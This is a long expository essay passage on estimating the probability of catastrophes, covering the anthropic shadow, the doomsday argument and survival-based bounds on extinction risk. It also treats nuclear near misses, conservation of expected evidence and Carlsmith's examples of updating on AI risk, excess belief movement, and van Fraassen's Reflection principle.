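They conclude that risk estimates based on the record of past catastrophes are too low, and that the error is worst for the deadliest events. Ćirković (2008) argues in *None Dare Call Them Catastrophes* that nobody could find traces of a 20-kilometre asteroid that hit Earth in the last million years, because we wouldn't be here if one had.

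Ćirković and colleagues illustrate the size of the error with a supervolcano. It has a 50% chance of erupting in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 100 such worlds, 50 have no eruption, and humanity survives in 5 of the other 50. Only 5 of the 55 surviving worlds, or 9%, have an eruption in their past, while the true probability of 50% is 5.5 times as high. For events that nobody could survive, the factor is infinite, and they say that estimates based on history then deserve no confidence.

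Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses about the risk of extinction over some past period, 10% and 50%, and humanity survived the period. Survival had a 90% chance under the first hypothesis and a 50% chance under the second, so ordinary updating lowers the credence in the higher risk from 50% to 0.5/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 36%. If survival can't count as evidence because nobody could have observed anything else, the credence should stay at 50%. If the risk is the same in the next period, someone who updates gives extinction a 24% chance, and someone who refuses to update gives it 30%. Once humanity has survived ten such periods, the updater's credence in the higher risk is 0.3%, while the other person's is still 50%.

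### Why survival still counts

The four premises are mostly uncontroversial, and the dispute is about whether the conclusion follows. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that it doesn't, because a rational credence depends on the evidence a person has and not on whether they could have had different evidence. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no danger of extinction. Both know that Earth has survived a long series of possible eruptions. Jill could have found a dead planet, so she can obviously treat Earth's survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything she knows about Earth's history. They differ only in who they are, and it's hard to see how that could be evidence about volcanoes.

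Thomas thinks the shadow seems plausible because people compare it with a different kind of case, such as a net with six-inch holes, where catching only big fish is no evidence about the small ones. That example assumes that the size of the holes has nothing to do with the fish. If somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the big holes would be evidence that there are no small fish. Similarly, the fact that anyone is on Earth to study eruptions is evidence that deadly ones are rare.

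The supervolcano example leaves out this evidence. Suppose the record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption, which humanity survived. One hypothesis puts the chance of an eruption in each period at 1/2 and another puts it at 1/11. Under both, an eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone. Among worlds where humanity survives, a record with exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times as common if the chance is 1/2, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues point to. However, humanity is about 281 times as likely to survive all 11 periods if the chance is 1/11. Together, these facts favour 1/11 by about 72 to 1. One head in 11 tosses of a coin, where survival isn't at stake, would favour a 1/11 chance of heads over a 1/2 chance by exactly the same ratio.

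Refusing to update on survival also leads to bad decisions. *Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford 2022) describes a game of Russian roulette with two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks a gun at random, pulls the trigger, survives, and has to play again. If survival is no evidence about which gun it was, the player should be indifferent between the guns and would switch for a trivial payment. But players who switch have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about 50% for those who keep the same gun.

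The player's attitude is also inconsistent over time. Before the first shot, anyone who wants to live would plan to keep the same gun if they survived. After surviving, a player who refuses to update no longer sees any reason to follow that plan, even though survival is the outcome it was made for.

The anthropic shadow still has defenders, including Turchin (2022), who argues in *A Pin and a Balloon* that it hides how fragile the world is, so that a sterilizing catastrophe may be long overdue and a small human action could set it off. His argument depends on the inference that Thomas and Crisford reject, and their case seems much stronger. Selection can distort a sample, as it would in a diet study that recruited only people who had reached 100. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, treats such distortion as an ordinary statistical problem that has nothing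 special to do with observers.

The dispute over the anthropic shadow argument matters less for nuclear war than it might seem, because most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors who could write about them. Even someone who accepts that argument should therefore count most of the years without nuclear war since 1945 as evidence about the risk.

### The doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie proposed a different argument that people underestimate the risk of extinction. Roughly 100 billion humans have been born so far. Suppose the eventual total is equally likely to be 200 billion or 200 trillion. If you reason as though you were picked at random from all the humans who will ever live, your place in the order of births is 1,000 times as probable under the smaller total as under the larger one. Your credence in the smaller total should then rise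 from 50% to 99.9%.

The main objection to the doomsday argument uses the *self-indication assumption*, on which your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more people in them. A future with 200 trillion people offers 1,000 times as many chances to exist as one with 200 billion, which exactly cancels the argument's shift towards the smaller number. The drawback is that this assumption also favours any theory that fills the universe with enormous numbers of people. The rival *self-sampling assumption*, on which you reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers, doesn't favour such theories, but it leads to the doomsday argument.

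Philosophers disagree about whether the doomsday argument can be answered in another way. Lewis's Principal Principle holds that people should usually match their credences to the known objective chances, and Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and objective chance*, develops a version that he says blocks the argument. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* maintains that every view except self-indication leads to the doomsday conclusion. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) defends the argument even against the reply that we should favour hypotheses with larger populations, and derives a risk of global catastrophe above 0.2% a year. It also acknowledges that the argument limits the number of future births rather than future years, so a species with a falling birth rate could still last a very long time.

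An estimate that can move from 50% to 99.9% depending on which contested principle is chosen is a poor basis for a forecast. The case for updating on survival is firmer because it doesn't depend on that choice in the same way. When Rose (2024) shared *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* on a discussion forum, a commenter, Trammell, showed that in a world lasting at most two periods, with hypotheses of 10% and 50% risk, both assumptions give the ordinary answer of 36%. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, found that self-sampling gives about 38.5% if there are two such planets. Trammell replied that the small difference comes from the doomsday argument and is not a reason to ignore survival.

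### Bounds from very long records

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, accept that observers will always find that their own planet has survived, so they use the date of Earth's formation as evidence instead. They consider events that would destroy or permanently sterilize a planet, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If such events were frequent, they argue, most civilizations would arise early in the universe's history, before the destruction reached them. Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, so they infer with 99.9% confidence that such events happen at most about once in a billion years.

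The physicist Adrian Kent objected in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005) that the inference works only for dangers that would have prevented the planet from forming, which excludes most of these. An asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet exists, so a high rate of impacts would be equally bad for planets that formed early and late. In their extended paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and rely on the late formation date mainly for vacuum decay. For black holes and exotic matter, they cite the survival of the other planets in the solar system. Thomas points out that the formation date isn't needed if survival is ordinary evidence. On that assumption, the survival of our region of space for 13.7 billion years implies, at 95% confidence, at most one such event per 4.5 billion years, a stronger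 bound than the one per 2.5 billion years derived from the formation date.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, apply the same reasoning to all natural causes of extinction together, including unknown ones. At a constant yearly rate μ, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). They ask how high μ could be before humanity's survival became implausible:

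| Record of survival | Yearly risk at which survival has a 1 in 10 chance | Yearly risk at which survival has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 22,800 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The starting date and the reference class change the answer here too, but all the limits are low. Even a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 is only about 0.1% a century.

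The three authors also tested whether an observation selection effect could undermine their result. A species may need a long time to develop science, and only lucky species may last that long. If science depends on a chance event that could come early or late, the limits change by less than a factor of two, even when the process is very slow. This is because, if the extinction rate were high, most species that developed science would have done so unusually early and would see a short history behind them. In their model, survival would stop being informative only if science needed a nearly fixed time, such as 195,000 years, which they find implausible. Thomas thinks survival would be informative even then, because lasting those 195,000 years is itself evidence of a low rate.

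### Why long records say little about new technologies

Humanity's ancestors lived with asteroids and volcanoes for millions of years, but not with nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude these newer risks from their limits, as do Tegmark and Bostrom. Tegmark and Bostrom cover only one human activity, particle physics, because cosmic rays have produced similar collisions naturally for billions of years. They put the yearly risk from accelerators below one in a trillion. Kent replied that under the most conservative assumptions in the safety study they cite, the experiments would be only 10 times less risky than nature, not 1,000 times.

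A long natural record of survival can fail to rule out a worrying risk. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent examined the argument that a collider at Brookhaven in New York was safe because cosmic rays had not destroyed the Moon. On the most conservative calculation, if the collider had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving so far. The Moon's survival therefore ruled out a high risk but not a risk of 1 in 10,000, which would still be far too large.

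The survival record for a new technology is much shorter. If nuclear weapons had caused a 0.1% risk of extinction every year since 1945, humanity would have had a 92% chance of surviving until now, so survival is very weak evidence that the risk was zero rather than 0.1%. For a technology that has been dangerous for only five years, even a 1% yearly risk would have left a 95% chance of survival. The risk may also be growing, in which case surviving the early years is even weaker evidence about the later ones.

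A forecaster could instead look at how earlier technologies turned out. None of the many technologies humans have invented has yet killed 1% of the world's population as a direct result of being new. This is a reason to start with a low estimate for any particular invention, but a weaker one if the invention shares features with the causes of past catastrophes. An engineered pathogen, for example, could spread from person to person as natural ones have.

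### Near misses

People often look at near misses when a short record provides too little evidence. A near miss shows both that something dangerous began and that it stopped. The model of Ćirković and colleagues assigns separate probabilities to a disaster happening and to its being lethal. Every disaster that humanity survives raises the estimate of how often disasters happen and lowers the estimate of how lethal they are.

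When the model is applied to nuclear crises and every value of both probabilities is equally likely at the start, it gives a 0.6% chance of war next year after 81 years without a crisis. One crisis that ended peacefully raises this to 0.8%, and ten, in ten different years, raise it to 1.1%. The estimate stays below 1.2%, the figure Laplace's rule gives for war directly, however many crises there were. A history full of close calls should therefore be somewhat more worrying than a quiet one, but less worrying than it feels, because every crisis ended without war.

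Whether a close call should raise an estimate depends on what the forecaster already knew. Suppose a fragile warning system has a 30% chance of producing a false alarm in a decade, and people catch such an alarm 60% of the time. For a sound system, the figures are 10% and 95%. A forecaster who learns both that an alarm happened and that somebody caught it should shift the odds towards fragility by a factor of 1.9. A forecaster who already knew about the alarm, and learns only that somebody caught it, should shift them towards soundness by a factor of about 1.6.

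How far the danger got is even more informative. Imagine four safeguards that a danger has to pass in turn. In a strong system each one independently fails 10% of the time, and in a weak system 50%. A forecaster begins with a 20% credence that the system is weak:

| What stopped the danger | Probability if strong | Probability if weak | New credence that the system is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first safeguard | 90% | 50% | 12% |
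| The second | 9% | 25% | 41% |
| The third | 0.9% | 12.5% | 78% |
| The fourth | 0.09% | 6.25% | 95% |

Escaping harm is reassuring if the first safeguard stopped the danger, but alarming if only the last one did. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A nuclear-safety supervisor at Sandia National Laboratories later wrote that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a major catastrophe. If that is right, the accident belongs near the bottom of the table.

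Often nobody knows how many safeguards were left in a near miss. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Someone who thinks his superiors would have launched if he had reported an attack should see this as a very narrow escape that depended on Petrov's judgment. Someone who thinks they would have waited for radar confirmation should see it as a danger stopped fairly early.

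Catching a false alarm in calm times is poor evidence that one would be caught in a crisis, when every officer in the chain may be more inclined to believe it. A near miss is also weaker evidence of safety if whatever stopped it might not work again. A switch that worked as designed will probably work next time, but an officer who broke with procedure may be replaced by one who follows it.

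## How far a rational estimate can be expected to move

If a forecaster puts the probability of a catastrophe at 5% and plans to update by conditionalization, the estimates they could hold next year must average 5%, weighted by how likely they think each one is. This is true even though they don't know what next year's tests, accidents and treaties will look like. It limits how likely a large rise or fall can be, and how much the estimate should swing back and forth along the way.

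### Today's estimate as an average of later ones

Suppose a piece of evidence E may or may not turn up. A hypothesis H can be true together with E or true without it, so the probability of H is the sum of the probabilities of those two cases. Writing each case as a product gives the law of total probability:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

A person who conditionalizes will have the credence P(H given E) in H if E turns up and P(H given not E) if it doesn't. Their current credence in H is the average of these two possible later credences, weighted by how likely each one is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI risk, discusses this result in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*.

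In the earlier example, a warning sign would move a 5% estimate to 13.6% if it appeared and to 2.6% if it didn't. The sign has a 22% chance of appearing, so the weighted average of the two later estimates is 5%. The average also equals the current estimate when evidence has many possible outcomes, and over a long series of findings, because each estimate in the series is the weighted average of those that could follow it.

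Nobody can therefore design a test that they expect, on average, to raise their estimate. If a test is very likely to raise the estimate a little, it must also have some chance of lowering it a lot.

### Updates in a predictable direction

A rational person can sometimes predict whether their next update will be up or down. Many people conclude otherwise, reasoning that anyone who could predict the direction would already have moved. Carlsmith gives the counterexample of a reader who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper that will settle it. The reader's estimate has a 99% chance of rising by one percentage point and a 1% chance of falling by 99. The reader can predict the direction with great confidence, but would be wrong to move to 100% before opening the paper, because they might have the wrong winner.

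Estimates with a deadline, which fall with each quiet year, work much the same way. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, an estimate for the next 75 years starts at 7.23% and should be 7.14% after one quiet year. The forecaster is 99.9% sure of this small fall, and the 0.1% chance of a jump to 100% exactly offsets it.

Carlsmith thinks people should usually expect new evidence to move them towards whatever they already consider likely. For example, suppose a study correctly identifies 80% of dangerous technologies and 80% of safe ones. Someone who puts the chance that a technology is dangerous at 10% has a 74% chance of seeing a reassuring result, which would lower their estimate to 2.7%, and a 26% chance of seeing an alarming one, which would raise it to 31%. So people who think AI will probably turn out fine should generally expect to grow calmer as evidence comes in. Someone who says the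 risk is small but privately expects to grow more afraid should ask why they expect that.

### What future alarm implies about the present

Carlsmith's main example concerns a future AI model that may turn out to be alarmingly capable. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that it will, and would put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. Their estimate today must then be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%.

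Many people in this position would give a much lower number. The model doesn't exist yet, nothing about it feels frightening, and so they might answer 10% without breaking the question into parts. Even those who do break it down may underestimate how they would react. If they guess that an alarming model would take them only to 20%, they arrive at 18% overall. Then the model appears, they find themselves at 50%, and it seems to them that they have learned something dramatic. But they had thought all along that the model would probably be alarming. (Why seeing a thing up close moves people so much more than expecting it is a question for psychology.)

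Carlsmith found this mistake in his own work. In a 2021 report he put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that capable systems able to pursue goals would exist by then at 65%. If nearly all the risk comes from such systems, the two numbers imply a risk of 5/65, or about 8%, once the systems exist. He realised that he would be far more frightened than that if he were looking at machines that outdo people in science, strategy and persuasion, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

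The same arithmetic applies to someone waiting for a particular signal. Carlsmith imagines a sceptic whose estimate stays below 0.1% because no leading scientific journal has published the argument for AI risk. If such a paper has a 10% chance of appearing within a few years, and would raise the sceptic's estimate above 1%, that possibility alone should put their estimate above 0.1% today. They can stay below 0.1% only if they think the paper is less likely to appear, or that it wouldn't raise their estimate that much.

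### Limits on rises and falls

Conservation of expected evidence also limits how likely an estimate is to reach any given level. Say the estimate is now p, and let a be the chance that it ever climbs to some higher value q. Imagine that the person stops updating at the moment it gets there. Each single update has an average change of zero, so the average of all the credences they could end up with is still p. In a fraction a of the possible futures the person stops at q or above. In the rest, the final credence can't be below zero. The average is therefore at least a × q, which means that a × q can't exceed p:

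chance of ever rising from p to q ≤ p/q

An estimate of 5% has at most an even chance of ever reaching 10%, and at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 50%. As Carlsmith states the rule, nobody should think their credence has more than a 1/x chance of growing x-fold.

Falls obey a different limit. When the probability of catastrophe falls from p to q, the probability of no catastrophe rises from 1 − p to 1 − q, and the same argument gives:

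chance of ever falling from p to q ≤ (1 − p)/(1 − q)

A forecaster whose estimate is 10% can be at most 0.9/0.95, or about 95%, confident that it will fall to 5%, and at most 50% confident that it will double to 20%. The limits differ because 10% is much closer to 0% than to 100%. If the estimate has a 94.7% chance of dropping to 5% and a 5.3% chance of rising to 100%, the average is still 10%.

| Estimate now | Greatest chance that it ever doubles | Greatest chance that it ever reaches 90% | Greatest chance that it ever halves |
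|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 1.1% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 50% | 11% | 94.7% |
| 40% | 50% | 44% | 75% |

These limits are tightest for people with extreme views. Carlsmith applies them to the philosopher David Thorstad's estimate of 1 in 5 million for AI catastrophe, which Thorstad later called too generous. Anyone who holds that estimate should think there is at most a 1 in 50,000 chance that they will ever reach 1%. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should think there is at most a 1% chance that they will ever drop to 99%.

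A single piece of evidence E also can't raise a rational credence in H above P(H)/P(E), because P(E) × P(H given E) is only one part of P(H). Evidence that someone thought 80% likely can raise their estimate from 5% to 6.25% at most, and evidence they thought 50% likely can at most double it. Suppose the sceptic at 1 in 5 million had thought it more likely than not that AI models would become as impressive as they now are. Seeing those models should leave the sceptic's estimate below 1 in 2.5 million. If it rises to 1% instead, either they hadn't expected such progress or their original number didn't describe what they believed.

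One person's large revision is still poor evidence of irrationality. A rational estimate can have a 50% chance of doubling and a 10% chance of rising tenfold, so both will happen to some careful people. Hundreds of people doubling their estimates in the same month is not much stronger evidence if they were all reacting to the same event, because that is closer to one surprise than to hundreds. The limits also assume that the person had at least roughly taken future evidence into account, which few people's estimates do. Carlsmith admits that, given his initial estimate of 5%, he should have assigned at most a 50% chance to later doubling it, but he suspects that the 5% was simply wrong.

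### The waterfall

People with low estimates should usually expect them to fall, but not always. Carlsmith credits the AI researcher Katja Grace with the example of a boat drifting down a river. The person in it thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign at the one-mile mark will say so. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them.

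The chance of death is now 0.8 × 10%, or 8%. At the one-mile mark, there is a 20% chance that a sign will appear, which would reduce the chance of death to zero, and an 80% chance that no sign will appear, which would raise it to 10%. The person is therefore 80% confident that they will become more worried about something they think probably won't happen. If they pass the mark without seeing a sign and then survive the drop, their estimate will have gone from 8% to 10% to 0%, and each change will have been rational.

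Someone might believe that human-level AI will probably arrive by 2070, that it would carry a small risk of killing everyone, and that hardly anything will show beforehand whether it will do so. They should grow more worried as evidence builds that it is coming, and much less worried after it arrives if all goes well.

This pattern depends on when the evidence arrives. If people could hear a big waterfall from a mile away, the person in the boat would have a 92% chance of learning at that distance that they were safe, so they would expect to grow calmer. Carlsmith considers it an open question how early the evidence about AI will arrive, so it's also unclear which way a moderate sceptic should expect to move first.

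In the waterfall case, too, the estimate can rise only a little. The missing sign can't justify a jump to 50%, because the person had already decided that its absence would put them at 10%. To get to 50%, they would need evidence about the size of the waterfall.

### Steady trends and "just update all the way"

Some people's estimates of AI risk rise slowly for years, and observers sometimes tell them to move at once to where the trend is heading. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* argues that this advice is often mistaken. It gives the example of a person who believes that AI will cause a catastrophe unless somebody first finds a way to make AI safe, which could happen at any time. Every month without a solution raises this person's estimate slightly, and a solution would lower it almost to zero.

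Suppose that a catastrophe will happen in ten years unless someone finds a solution first. At the start, each of the ten years has a 6% chance of being the year the solution is found, which leaves a 40% chance of catastrophe. After one year without a solution the estimate should be 43%, after five years 57%, and after nine years 87%. After five years there is still a 43% chance that someone will find a solution in time, although a critic who had watched the estimate rise might well say that it was obviously heading for 100% and should be moved there immediately.

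A steady trend can also come from an error. Someone who believes that one particular obstacle prevents dangerous AI should raise their estimate a lot when that obstacle disappears, but may instead raise it a little at a time because the conclusion is unwelcome. In that case the critic's advice is right. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the opposite error produces the same trend. Someone who raises their estimate slightly each time another acquaintance says they have started to worry may be counting the same piece of evidence many times. They should then undo some of the earlier updates, and extrapolating the trend would make the error worse.

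We can't distinguish these cases by the shape of one person's graph. It is more useful to ask what would have made the estimate fall, and how likely that was. In the example with the solution, that question has a clear answer for every year. A person who can't name anything that would have lowered their estimate has probably been updating badly, whether the estimate should be corrected up or down.

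### Measuring excessive movement

Some estimates swing back and forth with little net change. Suppose a forecaster goes from 10% to 30%, back to 10%, up to 30% again and back to 10%. Under the limits on rises and falls, each rise had at most a 33% chance of happening and each fall at most a 78% chance, so the whole sequence had at most a 7% chance. This makes the sequence suspicious, but anyone who picks the two levels after looking at the record will find suspicious patterns too easily, and most records are less regular than this one.

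*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives a test of rational updating that works for any sequence of credences. It measures movement by adding up the squared changes in credence, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), where p is the credence. Uncertainty is therefore 0.25 at a credence of 50%, 0.09 at 10%, and zero at 0% or 100%. The paper's central result is that, for someone who updates rationally, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

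Suppose one update moves the credence from p to p′. Because the average of p′ is p, the average of (p′ − p)² is the average of p′² minus p². The fall in uncertainty, (p − p²) − (p′ − p′²), has the same average, again because the average of p′ is p. Adding up the steps shows that the expected total movement equals the expected total fall in uncertainty. If the person eventually learns the truth, their uncertainty ends at zero, so the total movement they should expect is p(1 − p), where p is their starting credence.

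Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses and a credence that both will land heads. The credence starts at 25%, so the expected movement is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the credence falls to zero and the total movement is 1/16. If the first toss is heads, the credence rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total of 5/16. Heads and tails are equally likely on the first toss, so the expected movement is the average of 1/16 and 5/16, which is 3/16.

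The forecaster who went from 10% to 30% and back twice has a total movement of 0.16. Someone at 10% should expect a total of only 0.09 between now and the day they learn the answer. The forecaster has therefore already moved almost twice as much as expected over the whole period, and is exactly as uncertain as at the start.

The result holds on average, so a single record can exceed it by luck. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational updater who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of a total movement above about 2.07, whatever kind of evidence they receive. Their numerical work leads them to believe the true cut-off is nearer 1.31. Even a movement of 1.31 requires 131 changes of ten percentage points each, so one person's estimates of one catastrophe will rarely fail the test. The test has far more power when it combines many questions.

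They applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' movement was 20% greater than their reduction in uncertainty. Forecasters whose estimates moved unusually far on one question tended to show the same pattern on others, which suggests a personal habit. For prices on a large sports-betting market, movement and uncertainty reduction were nearly equal once the researchers had removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise.

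Excess movement has two main causes in their model: overreacting to new information and giving too little weight to prior beliefs. Either could affect someone who follows the daily news about a possible catastrophe. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, based on an experiment and data from betting and financial markets. Most news stories about a catastrophic risk are weak evidence. If the pattern carries over, readers will adjust their estimates too much after ordinary news and too little after important events.

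The test detects a tendency to drift back towards 50%, so it can't detect mistakes in updating from exactly 50%. It also can't show that a single record contains too little movement. If a disaster could strike on any day but never does, a forecaster will lower their estimate by tiny amounts until the deadline. In the earlier example of a 0.1% yearly risk, 75 quiet years produce a total movement below 0.0001, although the expected movement is 0.067. Almost all of that expected movement comes from the small chance of one very large jump.

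### Many small steps or a few large ones

In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, Thomas Kwa uses the same mathematics to argue that frequent changes of mind can be reasonable. The square of a one-percentage-point change is 0.0001. A person who starts at 50% and will end at 0% or 100% should expect a total movement of 0.25, which equals 2,500 such changes. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that is almost five a week. The expected number is 1,600 when starting from 20% and 99 when starting from 1%.

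The average can be a poor guide to what will probably happen. A person who starts at 1% and moves in steps of one point has a 50% chance of reaching zero on the first step. The average is as high as 99 only because, in rare cases, the estimate climbs and then wanders for a long time.

Steps of ten points have a hundred times the square of one-point steps, so the 2,500 changes become 25. With five-point steps, a rational estimate can be expected to change about 100 times starting from 50%, or ten times a year if the truth comes out in a decade, but only 36 times starting from 10%. A reader of Kwa's post reported that their estimate often moved by five points within one to three weeks. The reader concluded that they were updating too much, though they blamed unfinished thinking about the arguments more than bad reactions to news.

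A commenter called Lawrence objected that evidence may not arrive in small pieces. Suppose there is a 50% chance of catastrophe, equally likely to happen at any time in the next ten years, with no warning. The estimate would then fall by about a tenth of a point in an average week. The expected number of weeks with a change of more than one point would be one half, because such a change would happen only if the catastrophe did. A forecaster in this situation starts at the same 50% and has the same expected total movement of 0.25, but has an even chance of never changing the estimate by more than one point in a week.

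Kwa answered that his conclusion doesn't need perfectly even steps. Share prices move in bursts, yet the American stock market often changes by 1% in a week, while weekly changes of 10% happen only a couple of times a decade. He and Lawrence agreed that some models imply a one-point change in most weeks and others don't. Kwa thinks the evidence about AI mostly fits the first kind of model, since a new AI system brings test results, then public use, then months of research into how it behaves. This seems plausible for AI but much less so for asteroids, where years can pass with nothing to report. Kwa doesn't recommend aiming for a certain number of updates, and a forecaster who changed their estimate to meet a quota would only add noise.

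Carlsmith describes large swings in his own concern from one day to the next. Such volatility can be rational if the expected changes average out to zero, but he also reports Grace's suggestion that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once. If so, an estimate made on a gloomy day reflects the gloomy part of the evidence. Someone who suspects this could average estimates made on several different days, which would reduce the variation caused by which evidence they had in mind each day.

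### The Reflection principle

Conservation of expected evidence is about the credences a person would have if they conditionalized on true evidence. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a stronger principle in 1984, about the credences a person will actually have. According to his *Reflection* principle, someone who supposes that their later credence in a claim A will be r should have a credence of r in A, on that supposition, now:

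P(A given that my later credence in A is r) = r

A person who follows this rule treats their future self as an expert, so their credence today equals the average of the credences they expect to have later, however they arrive at them.

Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch book whose bets take place at different times. Carlsmith's example supplies the numbers. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to the arrival of an alarming AI model, and thinks that catastrophe would be 20% likely if it arrived. The forecaster also knows that its arrival would in fact push their credence to 50%, and that nothing else would. Setting aside the difficulty of collecting a bet on extinction, a bookmaker can proceed as follows:

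1. The bookmaker buys a $100 ticket on catastrophe from the forecaster for $20, with the agreement that the sale is off unless the forecaster's credence reaches 50%.
2. The bookmaker bets $6 against the forecaster's $24 that the credence won't reach 50%, which are fair odds for somebody who thinks it 80% likely to get there.
3. If the credence does reach 50%, the bookmaker sells the ticket back for $50.

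If the model arrives, the bookmaker gains $30 on the ticket and loses $6 on the bet. If it doesn't, the ticket sale is cancelled and the bookmaker wins $24 on the bet. The forecaster loses $24 either way, even though each bet looked fair when the forecaster accepted it.

### Expecting to become biased

Despite this argument, most philosophers find Reflection implausible, according to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) collects six kinds of counterexample. In one, from David Christensen, a person is about to take a drug that will make them 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Under Reflection, they should already be 99% confident of it. In another, from William Talbott, a person eating spaghetti knows that they will later forget what they had for dinner and, going by their habits, give spaghetti a 10% chance. They shouldn't adopt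 that estimate while they are eating the spaghetti.

Carlsmith's own counterexample involves a person who is afraid of flying and knows that they will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane. They shouldn't raise their estimate before boarding, because the fear they expect to feel isn't evidence about the aircraft.

Briggs repairs Reflection by requiring it only of people who are certain that they will learn true things and conditionalize on them. Hardly anyone can be certain of that, so Briggs also derives a version for people who expect to be somewhat biased. They should take the credence they expect to have and subtract the amount by which they expect it to exceed what the evidence will support. For instance, suppose you are 90% sure that a magician knows how a coin landed, and he is so persuasive that you will fully believe whatever he reports, even if he is guessing.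 If he reports heads, you will be 100% sure of heads, but he would be right only 95% of the time, counting lucky guesses, so the correction is 5 points.

The same correction applies to the forecaster who expects an alarming model to raise their estimate to 50%. Suppose they judge, while calm, that the model would justify 30% and that fear would add the other 20 points. They should then use 30% in the calculation, which makes their estimate today 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10%, or 26%. Their estimate would be 42% if they trusted their later reaction completely, and 18% if they insisted that the model would justify only 20%.

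Christensen objects to the betting argument on the grounds that bets at different times reveal only a conflict between a person's earlier and later beliefs, which is no worse than a disagreement between two people. Briggs thinks this goes too far, since people need some consistency over time to plan, and the standard betting argument for conditionalization also uses bets at different times. Briggs distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt. The bookmaker profits from the frightened forecaster because the forecaster correctly expects to react badly. Matching today's estimate to the panicked one would stop the loss, but the forecaster would have to adopt a number that they think the evidence won't support.

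Philosophers still disagree about where to draw that line. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* objects that Briggs's test for drawing it demands too much coherence and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt. Van Fraassen (1995) answered critics whose examples mostly resembled the case of Ulysses, who knew in advance that the sirens' song would disturb his judgment. His later defence of a more general principle doesn't rely on bets.

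Someone estimating the risk of catastrophe has to decide how far to trust their future self. Carlsmith mostly trusts his, because his future self will have seen more of what happens, but he adds that this trust must apply whether the future estimate is higher or lower. A person who would treat their future fear as insight but their future calm as complacency will overestimate the risk.

Briggs discusses a case from Luc Bovens that shows when a person should defer to their later self. A scientist has what looks like strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but knows that scientists in the same position usually come to doubt such discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs thinks the scientist should be doubtful now if the later doubts will rest on true and reliable evidence, though many readers feel that the scientist should stand by the result until the contrary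 evidence arrives. Briggs's advice also applies to somebody who has just read about an alarming experiment and remembers that the last several looked much less alarming once other researchers had examined them.

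## Changing an estimate without learning a new fact

Plain conditionalization applies only when a person becomes certain of a claim they had already considered. It doesn't cover cases where people change their estimates of catastrophe because they half believe a report, work through an argument, think of a danger for the first time, or find a mistake in their own method.

Steele and Stefánsson divide the rule into two requirements in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*. *Certainty* means the person becomes 100% sure of what they learned. *Rigidity* means their credences conditional on that claim stay the same. For example, someone who thinks war is 5% likely if a state puts its nuclear forces on alert should keep that conditional estimate at 5% after learning of the alert.

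### Evidence that remains uncertain

In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed keeping Rigidity and dropping Certainty. If an experience changes a person's credence in E to a new value q, without making E certain, their new credence in H should be:

P(H given E) × q + P(H given not E) × (1 − q)

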